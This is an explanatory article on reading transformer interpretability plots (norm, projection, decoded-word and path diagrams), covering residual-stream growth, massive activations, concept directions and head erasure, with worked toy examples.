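# Do plots of information flow across a transformer's layers and token positions show real computation?

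## What the plots show and what a claim of information flow says

An information-flow plot shows a language model's intermediate activity as a grid, with the model's layers along one axis and the words of the input along the other. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, colour the squares or join them with arrows, and often describe the result as a concept moving through the model. For example, a colour might appear at a city's name early in the sentence, then a few layers higher at the last word, where the model is about to name the country. That description is sometimes right, but a model in which nothing moved can produce the same picture. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what a square represents, which routes between squares exist, and what it means to claim that information flowed from one to another.

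### How a transformer fills the grid

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer in a stack then adds its output to these vectors, so after any layer, a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The word "cell" refers both to the residual-stream vector at one layer and token position and to the square that represents it in a plot.

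Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in content from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms whatever is already at the position. Write hᵢ(l) for the cell at position i after l layers. Then

hᵢ(l+1) = hᵢ(l) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

where aᵢ(l) is the attention output and mᵢ(l) is the MLP output, which the MLP computes from hᵢ(l) + aᵢ(l). The attention output is itself a sum over several heads that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the contribution of one head as

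Σ (over j ≤ i) αᵢⱼ · hⱼ(l) · W

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of position i's attention that the head gives to position j, and the shares for each i add up to one. The matrix W is fixed by training and determines which part of the source vector the head copies and where in the destination vector it goes. Because the weight is separate from the matrix, an observer can learn from a large attention weight where a head took content from, but not what the content was. The restriction j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

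The formulas leave out normalisation. Current models rescale the vector before attention and before the MLP. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant; the older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. This changes only the copy that enters the layer, not the stream itself. Doubling a cell's length therefore leaves the next layer's input unchanged, but halves the size of what that layer adds relative to the cell.

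After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at each position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The top cell of each column is therefore used to predict the token right after that position.

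These rules determine which routes content can take. Within a column, the residual connection carries content upward automatically. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer has added persists unless another layer deletes it by writing its negative. A bright vertical streak therefore needs no special explanation, because addition produces one whenever later layers leave the content unchanged. Between columns, only attention carries content, and only to the right. A single layer can carry it to any later position. Content that first appears in the top row of an earlier column can no longer affect the last column, because no attention layer remains to move it there. Content can also take a route outside the grid. To write more than one token, the model appends its output to the input and runs again, so content can leave at the top of one column and re-enter as text at the bottom of the next.

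Not every model fits the scheme. The exact update depends on the architecture, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) sets out: BERT normalises after the addition, and GPT-J runs attention and the MLP side by side on the same input. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a bigger departure. It replaces the single vector with several parallel ones, stacked in a matrix X, and updates them by

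X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

where F is the layer, A gathers the streams into one input, C spreads the output back over them, and B mixes the streams with each other. Content that no layer touches can therefore still shift from one stream to another on its way up. The model also compresses its attention entries along the sequence, so a sideways arrow may start from a group of tokens.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability tools assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams and found that two with similar contents were not interchangeable. When they set both to zero, restoring one repaired 82% of the damage to the output on average, and restoring the other repaired 67%. A plot that averaged the streams into one square would hide that difference.

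### Four pictures of one grid

A made-up model small enough to compute by hand shows what the main kinds of plot display. Its input is "Now Paris is in", and its vectors have two coordinates, one for France and one for everything else. The starting vectors are (0, 3) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for the other words. In layer 1, the MLP adds (4, 0) at "Paris". In layer 2, an attention head copies only the France coordinate. At "in", it gives half its weight to "Paris" and half to "Now", so it adds (2, 0). At the other positions, it attends only to "Now", whose France coordinate is 0, so it adds nothing. The unembedding matrix maps the first coordinate to "France" and the second to "the". The example ignores normalisation. Each cell below gives the vector's length, its projection onto the France direction, and its top-scoring word.

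| | Now | Paris | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 1; 0; the | 5; 4; France | 1; 0; the | 2.2; 2; France |
| Layer 1 | 1; 0; the | 5; 4; France | 1; 0; the | 1; 0; the |
| Input | 1; 0; the | 3; 0; the | 1; 0; the | 1; 0; the |

A plot of vector length, or norm, uses the first number. It shows that "Paris" changed in layer 1 but not that the change concerned France. Such plots suit questions about how much each layer changes the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) plots the length of each layer's addition relative to the stream's length in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network, and the layers in the upper half, except the last few, change the stream much less than those in the lower half.

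The second number belongs to the projection plot. To compute it, a researcher picks a concept direction v of length one and takes the dot product v·h in every cell. Since layers only add, the change from one row to the next splits exactly into an attention part and an MLP part:

v·h(l+1) − v·h(l) = v·a(l) + v·m(l)

The method makes the linear-direction assumption, which is that the amount of a concept in a cell equals the vector's extent along one fixed direction. The toy model satisfies this by construction, but for trained models it is a hypothesis with two parts that can fail separately. The first is that the direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) justifies following a direction across layers by noting that all components share one stream, which allows a constant meaning but doesn't guarantee it. The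 second is that the model uses the direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a term's parent category could be recovered linearly in four models, and accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. The recovered directions steered the models' word predictions to very different degrees, and often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

Decoded-word plots print the third entry. They apply a lens, a fixed map from an intermediate vector to scores for words. The simplest lens is the model's own unembedding matrix. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for such plots, gives an example using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The layer-20 cell at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The words may make the grid look easier to read than it is. Lincroft and colleagues gave a conventional version to thirteen philosophy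 graduate students, who struggled to connect the heatmap with the residual stream.

A path diagram uses arrows instead of colours. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat each token's vector as a node and each operation as an edge. They work backwards from the prediction and keep only the edges whose contribution to the resulting vector exceeds a threshold. In the toy model, the arrow of interest runs from "Paris" in layer 1 to "in" in layer 2.

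The top row of the table shows how the other three plots can mislead. Its brightest cell for France is at "Paris", with a projection of 4, compared with 2 at "in". The cell at "Paris" has no route to the word the model predicts after "in", so erasing it would not change that prediction.

### Readable, moved, used

A reader may draw three conclusions from a bright cell. The concept is *readable* there if an observer can decode it from the cell's vector. It *moved* there if it came from another cell by an identifiable route. The model *used* it there if the output depends on its presence in that cell. The colour alone shows at most that the concept is readable.

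A concept can be readable at a token position even though it did not move there from an earlier one and the model does not use it to predict the next word. Suppose a researcher collects a hundred sentences, half beginning "Marie said she" and half "Jean said he". A simple classifier, given the cell at the pronoun, recovers the gender of the name every time. A projection plot shows two bright cells, one at the name and one at the pronoun, and a reader infers that gender moved from the first to the second. But the classifier would do just as well with all attention switched off, because the pronoun's own starting vector already contains the gender. And if the model continues with "would" in either case, setting the gender coordinate at the pronoun to zero does not change the prediction.

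Researchers who work with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's vectors, know well that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on tasks that needed a linguistic property with networks trained on tasks that didn't, and probes did about equally well on both. A model can also give a wrong answer when the correct one is readable from its final layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where the model had just answered wrongly, a probe on that layer found the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing.

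The cleanest case comes from very small models whose task is fully understood. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. The nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the position of the bracket to be closed next were all decodable. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing the main distance directions barely lowered accuracy, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it noticeably, so the edit was strong enough to affect the model. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

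This is good evidence that a decodable variable can go unused. But depth and distance did have an effect when Sharma and colleagues edited them at a different point, inside the computation that determines where attention goes. A finding of "not used" therefore applies only to a particular place in the network and a particular output. The models are also tiny, and their task depends on retrieving one token, which favours sharp attention links over computation spread across many cells.

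### A definition of flow

"Moved" is the hardest of the three words to define, and the best attempt comes from theoretical neuroscience. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, consider a network of nodes that compute in discrete time steps and send results along edges. A message M enters at the start. M is a random variable, such as which of two pictures an animal sees. In a transformer, the layers can serve as the time steps, and M might be the city named in the prompt, varied over a set of prompts.

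Information about a message M can pass through a network at a step where no single signal, taken alone, carries any information about M. Suppose node A holds a random bit M and node C generates a fair random bit Z. Node A receives Z and sends node B a bit that is 1 when M and Z differ and 0 when they agree. Node C sends Z to B. B combines the two bits and recovers M exactly, yet each bit alone is independent of M. Under the obvious definition, information about M flows on an edge whenever the signal X on that edge correlates with M or, more generally, has positive mutual information with it, I(M; X) > 0. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.) By that definition, M vanished from the whole network for one step and then reappeared.

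Venkatesh and colleagues therefore require that a message absent from every edge at one step stay absent afterwards, and they arrive at this definition. Information about M flows on an edge E at step t if some set S of other edges at the same step, possibly empty, satisfies

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0

In words, an observer who already knows the signals on S can learn something about M from the signal on E. In the example, anyone who knows Z can work out M from A's signal. The three prove from this definition that whenever a node's output depends on M, an unbroken chain of such edges leads from the input to that node. Oddly, the definition also counts the edge that carries Z, although C never received M. No purely observational measure could avoid this, because the two signals are statistically interchangeable.

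Testing for correlation at each cell along a supposed path can thus miss a real route, as with the coin, or suggest one that does not exist. The second error can occur because two nodes may depend on M through separate branches from a common source, with no path between them. The Marie sentences have this form: the common source is the person who wrote the text, and the name and pronoun are both input nodes. Varying the name and pronoun independently avoids this problem, in line with the advice of Venkatesh and colleagues to keep messages independent when following more than one.

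Redundancy is a harder problem, because if two nodes deliver the same information to a third, the third may rely on either of them. Venkatesh and colleagues concede that resolving such cases may require intervention, which means changing a signal and observing the result. This redundancy can often arise in a language model, because attention can copy one fact into many columns. The definition is also impractical to apply in full, because it requires checking every set of edges, which becomes prohibitive in a fully connected network of more than about six nodes. For a language model, the definition is useful for clarifying that a claim of flow must specify a message, a set of prompts, and a chain of edges.

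Even a true claim that information flows through a node doesn't establish that the network uses it. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) describe a node that carries a lot of information about M but whose outgoing weights are all zero. They also describe a node that carries no information about M but acts as a gate, so deleting it changes how the output depends on M. Measured flow still had some practical use. In small networks trained on biased data, they measured how much information about a protected attribute such as race or gender each connection carried, weighted by the connection's strength. Deleting connections with larger flows reduced the output's bias more than deleting those with smaller flows.

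## Plotting vector length and projection onto a concept direction

The length of a cell's vector is the easiest quantity to plot, because it needs no concept, contrasting prompts or trained probe. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, computes the length ‖h‖ of each cell's vector (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), and colours the grid by length. In most models, whatever the prompt is about, rows get brighter towards the top and one column, usually the first, is far brighter than the others. Both patterns also appear in plots of projection onto a concept direction, where a reader can mistake them for signs of the concept.

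### Growth with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, an ordinary token's vector gets about 4.5% longer at each layer through most of the network. At that rate, it would become 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 times as long over 48 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes such growth as well known in pre-norm transformers, which normalise the input to each layer. The growth can be much larger than in GPT-2 XL. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports standard models whose vectors became up to 120 times as long as those in comparable "norm-agnostic" networks.

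The growth passes straight into any projection. For a concept direction v of length one,

v·h = ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the cell and the direction. If the angle stays the same from the bottom of GPT-2 XL to the top, the projection still grows 8.3-fold. The heatmap shows a concept that strengthens layer by layer, although its share of the vector has not changed.

Later layers do not receive a stronger signal in this case, because normalisation removes the length from the copy they read. With RMSNorm, ignoring its learned constants, the projection of that copy is √d cos θ, where d is the number of coordinates. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a coordinate of the stream can therefore become very large without much effect on what the next layer computes.

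The reverse case, which is easier to miss, occurs when an early layer writes a concept and no later layer changes it. The dot product stays constant, so the plot shows an even streak up the column. But the rest of the vector grows, so the concept shrinks to about an eighth of its original size in the normalised copy that later layers read.

Length also hides changes in content. When a layer adds a vector u to a cell's vector h, the squared length becomes ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2h·u. If u is perpendicular to h and 30% as long, the cell's vector grows by only 4.4%, close to the average growth per layer in GPT-2 XL, but turns by 17 degrees. If u partly opposes h, it can replace much of the content without changing the length.

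*LayerRoPE* lists designs that limit this growth. One multiplies each layer's normalised input by 1/√(l+1), where l is the layer's number, and another normalises each layer's output before adding it to the stream. A steeper gradient in one model's plot than in another's may therefore reflect only where the designers put a normalisation step.

### The bright first column

The bright column comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced their origin in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. They count each layer's attention and MLP as separate blocks, so Llama 2 7B has 64. The fourth block adds extreme values to a few coordinates of the first token, and the residual connection carries them through later blocks. The 62nd block cancels them by adding values of similar size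 and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the column keeps one colour for almost the plot's full height.

The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns its vector towards a particular direction s. The MLP in the fourth block responds to that direction roughly as

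output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s·h̃)²

where h̃ is the normalised vector and λₖ is very large for a handful of coordinates. Word meaning hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position in seven models, over 98% of the items produced a massive activation in every model, and the same items rarely did so in later positions.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in six models on 7,500 maths problems. The length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In each model, the jump came at the same layer for every problem. In Pythia 410M, a small open model from EleutherAI, it was always layer 5. The jump therefore cannot be evidence about what a particular problem made the model do.

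A single column of this kind can hide the variation in the rest of a heatmap. Suppose ordinary cells have lengths between 50 and 350, and the first token's length is 100,000. On a linear colour scale with 256 shades, each shade then covers a range of about 390. Every ordinary cell falls into the lowest shade, so the plot shows one bright stripe on a uniform background, even though the ordinary cells differ by up to a factor of seven. Capping the colour scale makes these differences visible, but the choice of cap creates other problems.

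The model does not need the stripe to predict text well. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared two versions of a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. One had a gate, which multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The largest coordinate they found was 17,536 in the standard version, at the first token in layer 8, and 378 in the gated version. They also trained a smaller pair on matched data, using the Pythia-410M design. The gated version again had smaller activations, and it predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 27.99 against 29.53.

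Massive activations also distort projection plots for unrelated concepts. In a unit vector with 2,560 coordinates, a typical entry is about 0.02. If that entry is multiplied by an activation coordinate of 17,536, that coordinate alone adds about 350 to the projection. An ordinary cell whose vector has length 100 and points in a random direction has a projection of about 2.

The first token is usually also an attention sink, which receives much attention but contributes little content. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere. Massive activations make the first token suitable because, after normalisation, the few giant coordinates dominate its vector. Tokens that had different vectors become nearly identical, which gives heads a stable target. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in Llama 3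 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The token's vector then stayed no more than twice as long as those of other tokens, and the share of heads that used it as a sink fell from the usual 85–100% to zero.

But a length plot is a poor guide to attention sinks, because models can form them in other ways. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, normalising each block's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed their measure of attention sinks, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%. Switching off weight decay, a routine training setting that pulls weights towards zero, raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink measure to 33.8%.

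Researchers often drop the first column. That usually works, but full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations too, and the position can depend on the random seed used for training. McClendon and colleagues compared models that differed only in this seed and found that the coordinates involved, the layer where they appeared and the token position all varied. Three versions of Pythia-410M had none of their three largest coordinates in common. Looking for the largest activations in each model is safer than assuming they sit at the first token.

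### From contrasting prompts to a direction

A projection plot needs a direction, and the usual way to get one is to subtract averages. A researcher collects prompts that contain the concept and prompts that do not, runs the model on both sets, and records the cell at a chosen layer and position, often the last token. *Selective Steering* (2026), which calls this difference-in-means approach the most established method, gives the computation for layer l as

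D(l) = μ₊(l) − μ₋(l),  v(l) = D(l) / ‖D(l)‖

where μ₊(l) and μ₋(l) are the average vectors with and without the concept. In the two-coordinate model of the previous section, the top cell at "in" is (2, 1) when the sentence mentions Paris. If the sentence named something unconnected with France, the cell would be (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so v is (1, 0), which is exactly the France direction. The researcher then takes v·h in every cell of a new prompt, one that played no part in building v.

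In a trained model, the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, whether or not the researcher intended it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions for risk-taking in four open models. They built one from commands such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", in a card game where turning over more cards is riskier, and another from statements of risky intent. They also built a direction from instructions to produce a large quantity, with no mention of risk. In all four models, the command direction was closer to the quantity direction (cosines from 0.24 to 0.45) than to the risky-intent direction (0.10 to 0.38). A plot of projections onto the command direction, labelled "risk", would therefore partly have shown the instruction to produce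 a large quantity.

Researchers can also derive different directions for the same concept. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions built from descriptions of risk-taking personalities were nearly at right angles to directions built from the model's own choices in the games, at every depth they compared. Two careful researchers could therefore both plot risk-taking and get unrelated pictures.

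Errors in the prompts or their labels can also give the wrong direction. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, used about 250 pairs of sentences for each of 17 concepts. Human raters later checked whether the negative sentences lacked the concept, and for three concepts many did not. The negatives for moral valence, for example, were morally bad rather than neutral, so the direction ran from bad to good instead of from absent to present. For another concept, data exfiltration, about 72% of the pairs had their labels swapped until Henry found and corrected them. If the swapped pairs were otherwise typical, the error would have reversed the direction and shrunk the difference to 44% of its true length. Normalising to length one would then have hidden the shrinkage, and the plot would have been dark where the concept was present.

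To check that a direction isn't mostly sampling noise, a researcher can split the prompts in half, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine between the two. Henry got about 0.97 in seven models but 0.76 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did a similar test on more than a thousand concepts, using 500 stories per half for each side of the contrast. For every concept in three models, the gap to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in the direction. High agreement shows that the prompts determine a direction precisely, but not that they isolate the right concept, since a consistent flaw in the prompts appears in both halves.

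### Dot product, cosine and standardised score

Once the direction is fixed, a researcher can colour the cells by the dot product, the cosine or a standardised score. The standardised score compares a cell's projection with those of neutral cells at the same layer, which have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The three scores can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose the vectors in a column grow in length from 100 at the bottom to 830 at the top, and neutral projections have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2% of that length. The table shows the scores for a concept whose projection starts at 10, in two cases. In the first, the angle between the cell's vector and the concept direction stays constant. In the second, an early layer writes the concept once and later layers don't change it.

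| Score | Formula | Angle stays the same | Written once, then left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | v·h | 10 → 83 | 10 → 10 |
| Cosine | v·h / ‖h‖ | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.012 |
| Standardised score | (v·h − μ₀) / σ₀ | 5 → 5 | 5 → 0.6 |

The dot product is the right measure for finding which layer added or removed something, because it is the only one of the three that splits exactly into the contributions of attention and the MLP. But it doesn't show how much the residual stream has grown, and a single massive activation can dominate it.

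The cosine is closer to what the next layer receives. But it doesn't show absolute amounts, so it falls whenever a layer adds unrelated content, and a reader may mistake this for the concept being removed. At a token with massive activations, the cosine depends almost entirely on v's entries in the few giant coordinates, so it is nearly the same for every prompt.

Standardising removes both the growth and any constant offset, but it also hides the size of the effect. At a layer where neutral cells hardly vary, a tiny projection gets a high score. The result also depends on which cells count as neutral. Suppose one reference cell in a hundred is a first token with a projection of 350, as in the example above. The standard deviation then rises from 2 to about 35, and a score of 5 drops to about 0.2, so the concept disappears from the plot.

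Giant coordinates also distorted Kim and colleagues' probe results. They trained linear probes to predict the next word from each layer of their two Qwen models. In layers 8 to 28, the standard model's probes did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, while the gated model's probes did far better. The difference almost vanished when Kim and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to a common spread and trained the probes for longer. The standard model's layers had therefore contained the information, but the giant coordinates had made it hard for the probes to learn.

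### What counts as a high score

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is much larger than chance would typically give. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to one and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one also averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 2,560 that is 0.02, so a cosine of 0.1 is five standard deviations from zero.

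In a real model, however, the cells' vectors cluster around a shared average, so even unrelated cells point in similar directions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) measured this in UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. In the middle layers, two randomly chosen text tokens had an average cosine of 0.75, and a text token and an image token averaged 0.65.

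Simple algebra shows what this does to a projection plot. Write each cell as h = m + x, where m is the shared average and x is the cell's own deviation from it. If the deviations of different cells are unrelated to each other and to m, the typical cosine between two cells is

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖x‖²)

so a value of 0.75 means that the shared part makes up three quarters of the squared length. The projection splits in the same way, into v·m + v·x, and the term v·m is identical in every cell of a layer. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.3 with m. Then an average cell has a cosine of about 0.26 with v, thirteen times the chance spread at d = 2,560, without containing anything specific to the concept. Subtracting two averages to obtain v does not prevent this. It cancels what the two sets of prompts share, but the remaining difference can still lie partly along m.

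The remedy is to subtract the layer's average vector, computed over varied text, from the vector in every cell before taking the projection. Differences in length need correcting first, because longer vectors would dominate the average. In another model in the same study, text vectors were about 19 times as long as image vectors, so *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* scales every vector to length one before subtracting the average.

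Directions for different concepts also resemble each other more than random ones do. *From Stories to Features* reports a median cosine of 0.163 between a direction for warmth versus coldness and 1,035 other concepts. Chance alone would produce a spread that wide only in a space of about 38 dimensions. Directions for unrelated concepts, built from the same kind of prompts, are therefore a better baseline than random directions. If a plot for "warmth" looks much like a plot for "punctuality", the pattern comes from the model or the method and isn't specific to warmth.

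### Directions that turn with depth

A researcher who plots a whole grid must also choose between one direction for all layers and a separate direction for each. The evidence is mostly against using a single direction, even though the residual stream that all layers share makes it seem natural.

Kocielnik and colleagues used several methods to compute risk-taking directions separately at each of the middle layers of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then compared each method's directions across layers. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 between directions two layers apart and close to chance between those eight layers apart. The one exception was a direction averaged over the model's own responses in a risk-seeking persona, which still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 between layers 14 to 16 apart.

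These numbers are enough to make a concept falsely seem to appear and disappear. Suppose the difference between prompts with and without the concept is equally large at every layer, and a researcher plots it along the direction from layer 20. The difference appears at full strength in layer 20, at half strength in layers 18 and 22, and hardly at all in layers 12 and 28. The concept seems to form, peak and fade, but the peak only marks the layer the direction came from. A researcher can test for this by repeating the plot with a direction from layer 14. If the peak moves to layer 14, the choice of direction created it.

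Henry's preprint covers more models and concepts. Henry divides each model's depth into zones around the layers where a concept is easiest to separate, then compares the concept's direction at the start of each zone with its direction at the end. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the average absolute cosine between these two directions was 0.285, compared with about 0.97 between two independent estimates of the direction at the same layer.

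The exact figure deserves little weight. Henry measured the 0.97 at the layers with the clearest signal. Directions at the start of a zone are noisier, so some of the apparent turning is estimation error. The average also depends on how finely the method divides the network, since a direction has fewer layers in which to turn in a narrow zone. Nobody else has repeated the analysis, and the current version of the paper withdraws several claims from the previous one. The advice to extract a direction just after a zone ends also lost its support. That layer did better than the zone's peak in 69% of cases, but it did better than other layers at a similar depth in only 53%, which is about chance. The observation that directions turn is better supported, because Kocielnik and colleagues found the same thing with different prompts and mostly different models.

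How can a direction turn in a stream where content stays put unless a layer cancels it? The difference of means obeys the same addition rule as the stream:

D(l+1) = D(l) + E(l)

where E(l) is the average amount that the layer adds with the concept present, minus the average amount without it. The old difference remains, and the total turns because the layer adds a new difference at another angle. "Rotation" therefore need not mean that any stored content has moved.

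However, addition alone cannot easily explain the results for layers that are eight apart. If later layers only added differences at right angles to the old one, the cosine between the old and new directions would equal the old difference's length divided by the new one's, for example ‖D(12)‖/‖D(20)‖. A cosine of 0.1 would then require the difference to become ten times as long in eight layers. If it grows less than that, and noise doesn't explain the low cosine, later layers must have removed part of what earlier layers wrote.

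Using a separate direction for each layer avoids the false peak but gives up the exact accounting. The change in projection from one row to the next becomes

v(l+1)·h(l+1) − v(l)·h(l) = v(l)·[a(l) + m(l)] + [v(l+1) − v(l)]·h(l+1)

The first term on the right is what the layer's attention and MLP added. The second is the effect of switching to a new direction, and it can be large even if the layer added nothing to the cell. Such a plot shows how well the concept can be separated at each layer. Because it doesn't track a single quantity across layers, an increase from one row to the next does not by itself show that the layer added anything there.

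Averaging the layers' directions into one is worse than either option. If 16 directions are at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of 0.25 with each of them. Kocielnik and colleagues found that comparing concepts layer by layer and then averaging the cosines gave values about eight times as large as averaging the vectors first.

Picking the single best layer has a drawback too. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, scores each layer by the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each set of prompts:

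S(l) = ‖μ₊(l) − μ₋(l)‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊(l) + tr Σ₋(l)))

Here tr Σ is the variance summed over all coordinates. In 35 models, the curve of S over depth often had several peaks, so a direction taken at the highest peak may miss what happens around the others. The result comes from another single-author preprint, whose method counts even slight bumps as zones without testing whether they are significant.

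### A few tokens carry most of the signal

Projection plots can lead readers to expect a concept to appear across the whole phrase that expresses it. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, using images and texts annotated to show where each concept occurs. They took the dot product with a concept vector at every token (in an image, a token is a small patch) and compared tokens inside the marked regions with tokens from samples that lacked the concept.

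In one test, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B Vision processed an image dataset, and each token was scored against a concept. The share of the concept's own tokens that scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens outside it rose with depth but peaked at about 40%, so more than half were hard to tell from background even at the best layer. Most images with the concept still had at least one token above that threshold. Goldberg and colleagues call these extreme tokens SuperActivators.

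Using only the extreme tokens made it much easier to detect whether a concept was present. On COCO, a standard photo dataset, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.83, against 0.69 for the next best method, which was to ask the model directly. On a set of texts labelled for emotion, it was 0.45 against 0.35. Including tokens beyond the top 5% to 10% of scores inside the marked regions made detection worse.

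Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified attention head that looks for the concept and also writes it. If sᵢ is the score of token i, the head updates it by

sᵢ(l+1) = sᵢ(l) + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ(l),  αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of γ sᵢ sⱼ

where λ and γ are positive constants. A high-scoring token attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more than a low-scoring one, and the gap between them widens. They prove that gaps near the top of the range grow fastest when a few high scores stand out from the rest, although the relative differences among the top tokens even out eventually. Real models contain heads that roughly fit the description. Removing those heads shrank the gaps more than removing random heads did.

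A dark word in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, and a moderately bright one is weak evidence that it is present. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the heatmap for "person" highlighted the same area as the one for "animal". Even a strict threshold, set at the 98th percentile of tokens without the concept, lets through 2% of those tokens, or about 40 cells in a grid of 40 layers and 50 tokens. The feedback in the formula could also explain why a column brightens with depth, since the head can amplify a small initial difference without any new evidence about the concept entering the prompt.

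### Content that later heads erase

A bright cell low in a column may hold content that never reaches the output, because a later layer has written its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a clear case in a four-layer model. They measured how much of a component's output b remains in the stream a at later points with the projection ratio

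PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

which is 1 when all of b is still there and 0 when none of it is. For one attention head in the bottom layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the next layer and then fell to 0.12 after the attention step of the layer above that. Six of the eight heads in that step were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the early head's output.

To check that the six heads were reacting to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the values the six heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the six heads receiving that output rather than on a coincidence of direction.

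Erasure makes direct logit attribution, a popular readout, misleading. The method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix and treats the result as the component's contribution to each word's score. This is a projection plot in which v is a word's unembedding vector, and it assumes that whatever a component writes survives to the final layer. Janiak and colleagues gave the model the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which it correctly continued with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the early head favoured "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input 300 times with unrelated text, the measured preference stayed the same. The head's output happened to align with "bottom" regardless of the prompt, and the later heads served to remove it.

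Across a sample of ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers, and replacing activations to measure a component's actual effect. Their evidence comes from one head in one very small model, so it doesn't show how common such erasure is in large models. Massive activations show that it can happen in them. The fourth block of Llama 2 7B writes enormous values that the 62nd block cancels before the output, so a readout that counted everything the fourth block writes would include those values.

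## Decoding each cell into words

To draw a projection plot, a researcher has to pick a concept first. A word grid removes that step. A lens scores every word in the vocabulary at each cell and the plot prints the winner, so the grid can show concepts that nobody thought to look for. The arithmetic is still projection, because the three lenses in common use all have the form

scores = U · norm(M·h + b)

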